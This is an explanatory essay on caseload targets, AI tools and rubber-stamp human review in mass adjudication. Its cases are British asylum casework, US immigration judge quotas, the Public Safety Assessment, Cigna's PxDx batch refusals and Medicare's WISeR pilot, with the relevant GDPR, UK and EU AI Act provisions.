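# Caseload targets and human judgement in AI-assisted adjudication

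## Mass adjudication: the people, the targets and the tools

Mass adjudication means deciding individual cases in very large numbers, as criminal courts, immigration tribunals and benefit agencies do. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues point out in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that US federal agencies decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined, and that state agencies decide millions more. In almost all of these systems, a person can still decide the case or object to the outcome. That person usually has many other cases, often has a target for finishing them, and increasingly has software that predicts, summarises or sorts. Critics argue that under those conditions the person merely approves an outcome already determined by the paperwork or the software. Others answer that officials keep the power to disagree and use it.

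In a hypothetical case, an Iranian man asks for asylum in Britain. A caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, interviews him about what happened to him and what he fears. The transcript may run to fifty pages or more. When deciding the claim, the caseworker has a language model's short summary of the interview and a chat window that answers questions about Iran from the government's country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools. The caseworker writes a refusal, which a second official may check for quality. The man appeals, a lawyer (if he finds one) argues that the caseworker misread the interview, and a judge decides whether the refusal stands. Up to four people have handled the file by then, all with other files waiting.

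### Backlogs and the counting of completions

The US immigration courts had 3.67 million pending cases and 557 judges at the end of December 2025, according to the *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Justification* (2026) from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department agency that runs the courts. That is about 6,600 cases per judge, not counting temporary judges and rehired retirees. In the last quarter of 2025 the courts completed about 62,000 cases a month. At that rate, they would need nearly five years to clear the docket even if nobody filed another case.

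The arithmetic of a backlog explains a good deal about how managers behave. The queue at the end of a year equals the queue at the start, plus new cases, minus decisions and withdrawals. *The UK's asylum backlog* (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026) gives about 82,000 new asylum applications, 108,000 first decisions and 16,000 withdrawals in Britain in 2025, so the queue shrank by about 42,000, to 49,000. An agency has little control over how many people apply, but it can control the number of decisions, which is the number of caseworkers multiplied by what each of them completes. Britain had around 2,000 caseworkers, who averaged 13 decisions a quarter. One more decision per caseworker per quarter would yield about 8,000 more a year without hiring anyone, whereas a new recruit reportedly needs 12 to 18 months to reach full speed.

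A throughput metric, such as decisions per caseworker, is a measure or target for how many cases a person, office or court finishes, or how quickly. Managers can use it to plan or make it a quota for each individual, as the Home Office has done for its asylum caseworkers.

A count of this kind covers only one office. When a refused claimant appeals, the case is complete at the Home Office, but the tribunal has a new one. The queue for a first asylum decision in Britain fell from nearly 119,000 people in July 2024 to 41,000, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of asylum appeals in the system reached a record 90,341 at the end of June 2026, according to Jones's *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (2026). Cuibus and colleagues attribute the growth in appeals during 2025 to more decisions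 and a larger share of refusals.

A workload standard starts instead from the estimated hours that a type of case needs, and uses them to work out how many cases one person can properly handle in a year. If a certain kind of felony takes a defence lawyer 20 hours, and the lawyer has 1,600 hours a year for cases, the standard is 80 cases a year. A lawyer with 160 such cases has only ten hours for each, even if the completion figures are good.

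### The harm that delay does

Faster decisions matter to the people whose cases are waiting, as well as to managers. A defendant jailed before trial loses days to an unproven charge and does not get them back if acquitted. Detained people who ask a US immigration judge for release or a lower bond stay locked up until the hearing.

Delay also harms refugees. Asylum seekers in Britain generally may not work while they wait, and those who are destitute get £49.18 a week in addition to housing, or £9.95 if they live in a hotel that serves meals. Cuibus and colleagues point to research linking long waits with social exclusion, poor mental health and, among people who later receive protection, worse employment years afterwards. An earlier version of their briefing, from the Migration Observatory (2023), cites a study of asylum seekers in Sweden who found the open-ended wait itself intensely distressing.

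Delays can leave a disabled claimant without rent money or treatment. In 2011 a US appeals court held that delays in the veterans' system deprived veterans of mental health care without due process. The legal scholars Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman cite the ruling among signs of crisis in the administrative courts. The full court vacated it the next year, but the harm it described did not depend on the legal question.

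Governments also give reasons for reducing backlogs. The Executive Office for Immigration Review argues that a large backlog attracts more people with weak claims because they can stay while they wait. The agency was asking Congress for money when it made this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. Cuibus and colleagues note a related problem: people who wait for years form families and other ties, which makes them harder to remove if their claims fail. When the British government cleared its backlog of modern slavery cases, the Home Office's *Modern slavery decision backlog cleared* (2026) listed earlier certainty for victims as one benefit.

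The case for quick decisions does not justify wrong ones. A claimant who is wrongly refused after four months and then waits two years for an appeal has waited 28 months in total.

### What each person is there to add

A defence lawyer tests the state's case by checking whether the evidence supports the charge and looking for facts that the police did not record. The lawyer also tells the client what an offer is worth. This role rests on the theory that officials make fewer mistakes when the person affected can contest what they say. The US Supreme Court adopted that theory for welfare hearings in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

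The theory depends on someone being able to contest the case. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe American state courts where, in the typical civil case, a bank, debt buyer, landlord or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, faces an individual without one. These courts still provide notice, a hearing and the possibility of appeal, but most cases are not really contested. The paper is about civil justice, but a criminal defendant whose appointed lawyer has no time for the file may face a similar practical problem, despite being in a different legal position.

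The caseworker finds the facts, then either decides the claim or recommends a decision. The Home Office's guidance for interviewers, *Asylum interviews* (2025), gives the purpose of the interview as obtaining the information that establishes, as far as possible, whether the claim meets the requirements to succeed. Everyone who later handles the claim relies on the caseworker's record. If the interviewer never asks our Iranian claimant about his brother's arrest, the arrest will be missing from the transcript and from any summary of it.

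An immigration judge in the United States decides whether the government may remove a person and whether that person qualifies for asylum or other relief. A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant is released before trial, and on what conditions. Traditionally, common-law judges rely on the two sides to present the facts. Where one side cannot, Marcus and colleagues want judges to draw out the relevant facts themselves, an idea they take from Judge Henry Friendly, who proposed it in the 1970s. This would presumably lengthen each hearing, and crowded courts are already short of time.

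At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a team of attorneys reviewed randomly selected draft decisions to correct substantive legal mistakes, according to Ames and colleagues. In British asylum work, quality checks include whether the caseworker considered every document the claimant submitted, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). Unlike an appeal judge, who sees only contested cases, a reviewer who draws cases at random also sees mistakes that nobody complained about, including wrongly granted claims. But reviewing takes skilled people away from deciding cases, and officials at the agencies that Ames and colleagues studied spoke of a "quantity-quality" tradeoff.

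### How a risk score works

A risk score is a number or category that predicts an event, such as a missed court date or harm to a child, from recorded data. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use at bail hearings, is a good example because its whole formula is public. It separately predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence.

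Its makers worked from past cases. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers took 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and identified the nine factors that best predicted the three outcomes. They had hundreds of factors to choose from, and a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) explains that they chose by predictive ability. The points for each factor appear to come from logistic regression, in the reading of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. That method fits an equation of the form

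log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded fact and each b is its weight. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds of the outcome multiply when x rises by one and nothing else changes. Rounding the odds ratios to whole numbers turns the equation into a checklist. The Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points:

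| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
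| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

*One point in total for a prior conviction of either kind.

In an invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old for stealing a car while a shoplifting charge against him is still open. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one hearing last year. His missed-hearing score is based on 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which convert to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. His new-arrest score is based on 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which convert to 5 on the same scale. He gets 2 points for violent arrest, so his report carries no warning flag, which requires at least 4. If the prosecutor had dropped the shoplifting charge the week before, his new-arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5, but his missed-hearing score would still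 have been 4.

No factor records why he missed that hearing. Perhaps he was in hospital; his lawyer can say so and the judge can take it into account. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point with a small model. The software predicts from the recorded facts alone. The judge has those facts and others that the software lacks, but is also influenced by noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. So a judge who departs from a score may be using better or worse information than the software.

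Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each locality must write a table matching risk scores to conditions of release. Deciding how strict a condition each level of risk justifies is a policy choice that a regression cannot settle. The judge may then follow the tool's recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation. A judge who follows the table in 170 hearings out of 200 has an agreement rate of 85% and has made 30 overrides. The rate would be the same whether the judge thought about all 200 cases or only the 30 that were overridden.

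Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation behind the score, requires courts to calculate it with software, not by hand, to avoid human error. Under its *PSA Requirements* (2022), the report must also show the defendant's result on each factor, so a lawyer can check the inputs in a few minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in use around the world are still classical statistical models of this kind. They could identify only one working system of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

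### Summaries, search and triage

The newer tools are language models, which work on text. Both of the Home Office's asylum tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from a campaign group that wants the government to suspend the tools. The search assistant, which finds and condenses country information, was in full use by July 2025. The interview summariser, which turns the transcript into a short document, followed in April 2026.

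Unlike an ordinary search engine, these tools write new sentences, which may leave out a fact on which the claim depends. Anyone can recompute a risk score from the table above, but finding what a summary has omitted requires reading the transcript. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide and cannot use the summariser to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the output against its source. These statements can both be true, in which case catching an omission depends largely on how carefully a busy caseworker reads fifty pages after reading the summary.

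Triage systems send some cases to a quick procedure and others to a slow one. Either software or a simple rule can do the sorting. In 2023 the Home Office began deciding older asylum claims from citizens of six countries, including Syria and Eritrea, typically on a written questionnaire with no interview, because it expected most to be well founded. An earlier scheme, the Detained Fast Track, held adults whose claims officials thought they could decide within 14 days. From 2008 to 2010, officials refused about 99% of the claims in it. They had also selected those claims, so it is unclear from that figure how many refusals the speed caused. Legal challenges forced the government to suspend the scheme in 2015.

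Sorting determines how much human attention a case will get, and it happens when officials know least about the case. According to Cuibus and colleagues, the UN Refugee Agency has argued that any fast track for claims that look weak needs a way out for applicants whose cases turn out to be complex. This safeguard works only if whoever handles the fast track reads enough of the file to notice the complexity.

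## When a human decision-maker is a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a person who has the formal power to decide or object but does not change outcomes in response to the facts of the case. The definition does not depend on how often the person agrees with the tool, the plea offer or the draft decision. Agreement is easy to count, but a very good reviewer and a useless one can have the same agreement rate.

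Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. Reviewer A never overrides it, so all 50 errors remain. Reviewer B overrides it 50 times, 40 of them rightly. This removes 40 errors and adds 10, because reversing a correct yes-or-no answer makes it wrong, so 20 errors remain. Reviewer C also overrides it 50 times but picks the cases at random. Since the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, C probably corrects only two or three errors and makes about 47 correct answers wrong. That leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the tool made alone.

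| Reviewer | Overrides | Right overrides | Errors left | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 20 | 95% |
| C | 50 | about 2.5 | about 95 | 95% |
| D | 50 | 20 | 60 | 95% |

After review, the number of errors equals the number the tool made, minus the correct overrides, plus the incorrect ones. A reviewer therefore improves on the tool only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

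B overrides 80% of the tool's wrong answers and about 1% of its right answers. C overrides 5% of each, so the facts make no difference to what C does. By the definition, C is as much a rubber stamp as A, although the term seems odd for someone who does override the tool.

Reviewer D is harder to classify. D catches 40% of the tool's errors and changes about 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so D is clearly reacting to something in the files and is not a rubber stamp. Yet D leaves ten more errors in the 1,000 cases than A, who could have done the job without reading the files, so the people in those cases would still, on the whole, be better off with A.

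To count the correct overrides, an agency has to know the right answers, which usually means asking someone else to decide a random sample of the cases from scratch.

### Refusals signed in batches

Health insurers, like benefit agencies, decide claims in bulk. In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how one of the country's largest insurers handled this requirement.

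Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system uses a list of the tests and procedures that the company will pay for with each diagnosis. Software compares claims with the list and sends mismatches to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former Cigna doctors said that the directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

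Company records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Every month, the directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

A conventional refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it let the company cheaply identify claims that it had a right to refuse. He may be right about most of them, but the doctor's signature still added nothing, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't respond to the facts in it.

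Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the record and found, seven months after the test, that it had been justified. The doctor who handled the first appeal had evidently looked at the records, so signing in bulk cannot explain that mistake, which looks more like the work of reviewer D.

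Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created PxDx to speed up payment. Its lawyers responded in more detail in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought in California. They said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agree to a refusal, and can reverse it on appeal. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

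This dispute raises the question of what counts as a fact of the case. If a policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor may need only the test and diagnosis codes to apply it, and a very short look might be enough. But van Terheyden's outside reviewer relied on his medical record, which those codes could not have supplied.

The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that an algorithm cannot make that decision merely "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage of the case he had to take the patients' allegations as true, including the 1.2 seconds. He dismissed three of the six patients' complaints about PxDx because he found that none of their claims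 had gone through it.

The patients' separate demand for the unpaid benefits failed. The remaining dispute is about who made the decisions, regardless of whether they were right. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) schedules arguments until March 2027 over whether the suit can cover other patients, so a trial on how the doctors worked is some way off.

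Appeals give some indication of how accurate refusals are. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. ProPublica reported that members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so roughly 16% of all the refusals were overturned. These were not PxDx refusals, and people presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the 80% success rate cannot be assumed to apply to those who didn't appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals.

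### Compulsory human review in Medicare

Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. Private companies, which the government encourages to use AI, review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the programme.)

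The company earns a share of the savings when it refuses a request, and loses that payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal. So the clinician who checks the refusals works for a business that profits from them. To counter this, CMS audits the company and pays it less for inaccurate or late decisions. Doctors can also resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, which gives the company a reason to decide correctly the first time.

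These incentives may be weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. EFF also reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions", according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

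CMS picked these treatments because it thought many of them wasteful, so clinicians who review each case carefully could still refuse a large share of requests. To judge whether the clinicians are rubber stamps, we would need to know how often they rejected a refusal that the software had recommended, and whether they were right to do so. The figures that EFF describes cover refusals and delays instead. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reported that CMS and one of the companies declined to explain the logic of that company's algorithm.

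The reviewers also have a deadline. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the companies 72 hours to answer a request, but they often missed that target in the early months, and one request waited 83 days. Shortly before the launch, another contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The compulsory human review applies to refusals, so automatic approval bypassed it.

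The pilot changed what care patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found that, over the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer of the targeted spinal injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Treatments outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes a general fall in demand an unlikely explanation (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026).

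Neprash says the data cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from requests doctors never sent, in which case the approval rule changed the outcome before any reviewer saw a file. The gap narrowed after the first three months. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and the pilot was still running in November.

### A perfect tool and a lucky plea

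A reviewer who has approved a tool's answer in 1,000 cases, when the tool was right every time, may or may not be a rubber stamp. It depends on what she would have done with a wrong answer. If she reads each file and would have objected, her review makes the outcomes depend on the facts, even if she never has to object. If she signs without reading, she is a rubber stamp, and the outcomes are right only because the tool is. Her manager could find out which is true by slipping in a few files with answers the manager knows are wrong.

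It is fair to ask whether anyone should pay her to read. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that where a system performs substantially better than people, organisations should effectively bar staff from interfering with its outputs. Reviewer B shows why they have a point. Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer reduces errors only if

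c × e > f × (1 − e)

For B, c is 0.8 and f is about 0.01. When the tool is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, B catches 40 errors and creates about ten new ones. If the tool improves until it is wrong in only 13, B catches about ten errors and still creates about ten. With any further improvement, B creates more errors than B catches, even though B is as careful as before.

The tool's error rate, e, is hard to know because asylum claims and child-protection referrals have no known correct answers to check against, and the rate may change when different people start to apply. Zerilli and colleagues also limit their advice to the parts of a task that machines do better. They would leave people the parts that call for empathy and judgement, though in many of these systems the two are hard to separate.

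In the plea case, a defence lawyer with no time to review the file advises a client to accept an offer, and a full investigation would have led to the same advice. The outcome for that client is the same as it would have been with a diligent lawyer. But if the lawyer gives the same advice to 100 clients, and investigation would have supported it for 90, the advice is right 90% of the time even though it doesn't depend on the evidence in any of the cases.

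That lawyer is a rubber stamp for all 100 clients, although only ten were wrongly advised. A colleague who investigated every file and advised 90 clients to plead guilty would have nearly the same record at the courthouse. But the 90 clients whom the hurried lawyer advised correctly still lost something, because neither they nor the lawyer could know that they were not among the ten.

### Accuracy, answerability and being heard

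People want a human in the process for several reasons. A human may catch errors in the tool's output or the paperwork. People also want someone who can explain the decision and whom a court or an employer can hold to account. And they want to be able to put their side to somebody with the power to act on it.

Van Terheyden complained that "someone with no knowledge of me" had second-guessed his doctor's judgement. A more accurate list would not address that complaint. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that writing on human control of AI usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and much less on the person the decision affects. Even if WISeR's clinicians read every file carefully, a patient would still depend on a doctor's office to pass information to them.

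These aims can conflict. A judge who lets a defendant explain a missed court date has given him a hearing, but may then predict his behaviour less accurately than a risk score would. If accuracy were the only aim, a good enough tool would make the judge unnecessary at that stage. Anyone who defends the judge's role on the other two grounds has to show that the judge actually listens to the defendant and answers for the result.

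People who must answer for decisions they don't control are worse off than if they were not answerable at all. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator closest to a failure absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

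One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

PxDx refusal letters carried doctors' signatures, and journalists later published several of the doctors' names, but executives had designed the list, the batches and the scorecards. The analogy with a control-room operator holds only up to a point, because a medical director can open a file or refuse to sign, and has professional duties that the operator does not. How much blame the signatory deserves depends on how far the employer had already fixed the time for each case and the consequences of working more slowly.

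### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If they routinely apply automated profiles with no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

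This test is close to the definition of a rubber stamp above, and it is the core of what lawyers call meaningful human involvement. Reviewer A would fail it if A never considered a file. Reviewer C is an awkward case because C does influence the result.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a debt, and banks use the score when they decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would deny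 having made a decision.

A decision may therefore fall under Article 22 even when an official signs it off. It is less clear how a court should recognise strong reliance. Reviewer B follows the tool 95% of the time after real thought, but a court that inferred reliance from agreement rates alone would treat B and C alike. Ruschemeier and Hondrich go further in *Automation bias in public administration*, arguing that the division between fully automated and human decisions is untenable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are lawful.

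The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

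The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Organisations may now take most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, human review now comes after the decision instead of before it, and helps only those who ask for it. Tighter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Our Iranian asylum seeker's claim would almost certainly involve such data.

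British officials must also follow older rules of public law. When Parliament gives them a discretion, they may not "fetter" it by blindly following a policy, or hand it to an outsider without authority. Zerilli and colleagues think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. On this view, a caseworker who adopts a summary without thinking may have acted unlawfully even if the outcome was right.

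Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Many systems used in asylum, public benefits and the courts are classed as high-risk. The policy researcher Ben Green objects that people often cannot provide the oversight such rules require of them.

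Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this sort. The Commission's proposal did not change the wording of Article 14.

The United States has no general law on the subject, so the Cigna patients are relying on the wording of their insurance plans and on a California statute that allows only licensed professionals to refuse requests on medical grounds. The judge in their case said that a doctor who allegedly spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm. The European and British provisions specify no minimum review time, so an agency could appoint a trained official with full authority to reverse the tool, give that official 200 files a day, and argue that it had complied.

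### The argument from time

Critics of caseload targets and AI tools make an argument that begins with those 200 files. It has four premises:

1. Targets cut the time per case below what independent judgement needs.
2. People who are short of time take the ready answer, such as a plea offer, a risk score or a summary.
3. More time would have changed outcomes.
4. A person who cannot catch errors is no check.

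If all four are true of an office, its officials are rubber stamps, whatever powers they hold on paper.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Supporting the first requires comparing the target with a sound workload standard, since a target might also cut wasted time. The second is a claim about behaviour, and it could be wrong because a hurried official may ignore the tool and go by habit. The Cigna records, if accurate, support both premises about as strongly as any records could.

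They support the third premise much less, because they don't show how many of the 300,000 claims a careful doctor would have paid. To find out, someone would have to decide a sample of them again, this time with the files open, or compare similar cases that received different amounts of time for reasons unrelated to their merits. The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, but it concerns only accuracy, and an official who catches no errors might still give a claimant a hearing.

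The effect of extra time depends on how reviewers use it. With another hour per file, reviewer A might start to read and become like B, or might become like D, which would leave the office with a longer queue and more mistakes.

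## Completion quotas and the quality of decisions

A completion target may reduce wasted time or time spent thinking, and the output figures look the same either way. The US immigration courts have tried a quota for each judge, then no quota, then goals for whole courts. So much else changed over those years that it is hard to tell how the targets affected decisions. The evidence from patent examination is better because researchers could follow the same examiners as their time per application shrank.

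### Seven hundred cases a year

In January 2018 the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) set goals for each immigration court. One was to complete within a year 85% of cases in which the person was not detained, according to *EOIR outlines new performance measures*, a summary by the Catholic legal network CLINIC. Two months later the agency announced a quota for individual judges that would start in October.

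Under EOIR's performance plan, a satisfactory judge had to complete 700 cases a year, keep a remand rate below 15%, and meet at least half of a set of timing benchmarks. (A remand is an order from the Board of Immigration Appeals or a federal court that sends a case back to the judge.) A judge was rated unsatisfactory for completing fewer than 560 cases, having a remand rate above 20%, or leaving more than a quarter of full hearings unfinished on the day first scheduled. The last rule directly affected judgement, because a judge who adjourned a hearing so that a claimant could get a document from abroad moved closer to an unsatisfactory rating.

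The agency's director told the judges that the purpose was to manage cases efficiently while preserving their discretion and due process (McHenry (2018), in *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics*). A Justice Department spokesman said that judges already completed 678 cases a year on average, according to ABA Journal's *Justice Department imposes quotas on immigration judges, provoking independence concerns*. If so, the average judge had to complete only 3% more cases to meet the quota.

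Ashley Tabaddor, the president of the judges' union, replied that 700 cases left about two and a half hours for each. She called that pace impossible for complicated asylum claims, which can involve hundreds of pages of documents and hours of testimony, as Long (2018) reported for the Associated Press.

Both could be right, because judges have different mixes of cases. Suppose an asylum hearing takes six hours and every other case takes one. A judge with 1,750 hours a year can finish 210 asylum hearings and 490 other cases, or 700 in total. A judge whose 700 cases include 300 asylum hearings needs 2,200 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Not Meeting DOJ Production Goals, House Told* reports that in the quota's first year individual judges completed between 36 and more than 2,000 cases, and that over half of them missed the goals. Differences that large must partly reflect what was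 on each judge's docket.

Tabaddor also objected on legal grounds that a judge whose job depends on completing cases has a personal interest in decisions such as refusing an adjournment. In The Texas Tribune's *Immigration judge says quota mandate will do more harm than good* (2018), she said that parties would wonder whether the judge was ruling to meet a quota, and that this would give them a ground of appeal and slow the courts down.

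The first year's figures do not support the prediction about appeals. Appeals rose by 27% between the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years (EOIR, *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending*, 2026), while completed cases rose by 42%. This is a rough test because some of those appeals followed decisions from the year before, and it does not address the objection about fairness.

On 19 October 2021, under a new administration, the chief immigration judge suspended the individual quota and promised new measures that would accurately reflect a judge's workload. AILA's *Imposing Numeric Quotas on Judges Threatens the Independence and Integrity of Courts* reproduces the chief judge's message.

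The table below combines completions from EOIR's *Pending Cases, New Cases, and Total Completions* (2025) with staffing from EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026). Completions for the last two years come from EOIR announcements (2025, 2026). Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Judges at year end | Cases completed | Completed per judge (rounded) | Individual quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
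| 2018 | 395 | 195,146 | 490 | No |
| 2019 | 442 | 277,075 | 630 | Yes |
| 2020 | 517 | 232,311 | 450 | Yes |
| 2021 | 559 | 115,959 | 210 | Yes |
| 2022 | 634 | 314,788 | 500 | No |
| 2023 | 734 | 526,648 | 720 | No |
| 2024 | 735 | 704,514 | 960 | No |
| 2025 | 634 | Over 722,000 in 11 months | 1,140 in 11 months | No |
| 2026 | 753 | Nearly 974,000 | 1,290 | No |

These counts include supervisors and judges who joined late in the year, which may be why the 2018 figure is 490 rather than the department's 678.

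Output per judge rose by about a quarter in the quota's first year, as its designers intended. The pandemic then closed courtrooms, so the next two years show little about the quota's effect. By 2024, judges no longer had a personal target of 700 cases, yet on average they completed far more than in any year under the quota, so something else must have driven that increase.

### Goals for whole courts

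When the agency's acting director issued new goals in September 2025, she emphasized the 2024 figure. In *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, Owen (2025) argued that judges had "easily" passed 700 without being required to, and that the critics who had called the number unrealistic had kept quiet about it. She dismissed the earlier debate as "pearl-clutching" and objected to the word "quotas".

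Her argument answers the claim that no judge could complete 700 cases, but it is weaker on whether judges could complete that many well. Under the memo's definition, an order terminating a case, a removal order and a grant of asylum each count as one completion. A judge can dispose of an uncontested case in minutes, so judges could average 958 completions whether they held many careful asylum hearings or very few.

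The 2025 goals apply to courts, not individual judges. Each court should complete 95% of new non-detained cases within a year and 95% of detained cases within 60 days, and finish 95% of full hearings on the first scheduled date. Owen gives three reasons for the goals: almost every American trial court uses time standards of some kind, the backlog had reached historic levels, and the figures help managers find the courts that need more staff or attention.

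The new list has no equivalent of the 2018 remand ceiling. Its only item on quality requires complete and accurate records. Owen reminds supervising judges to ensure that their colleagues decide impartially and follow the law, but nothing in the list measures this.

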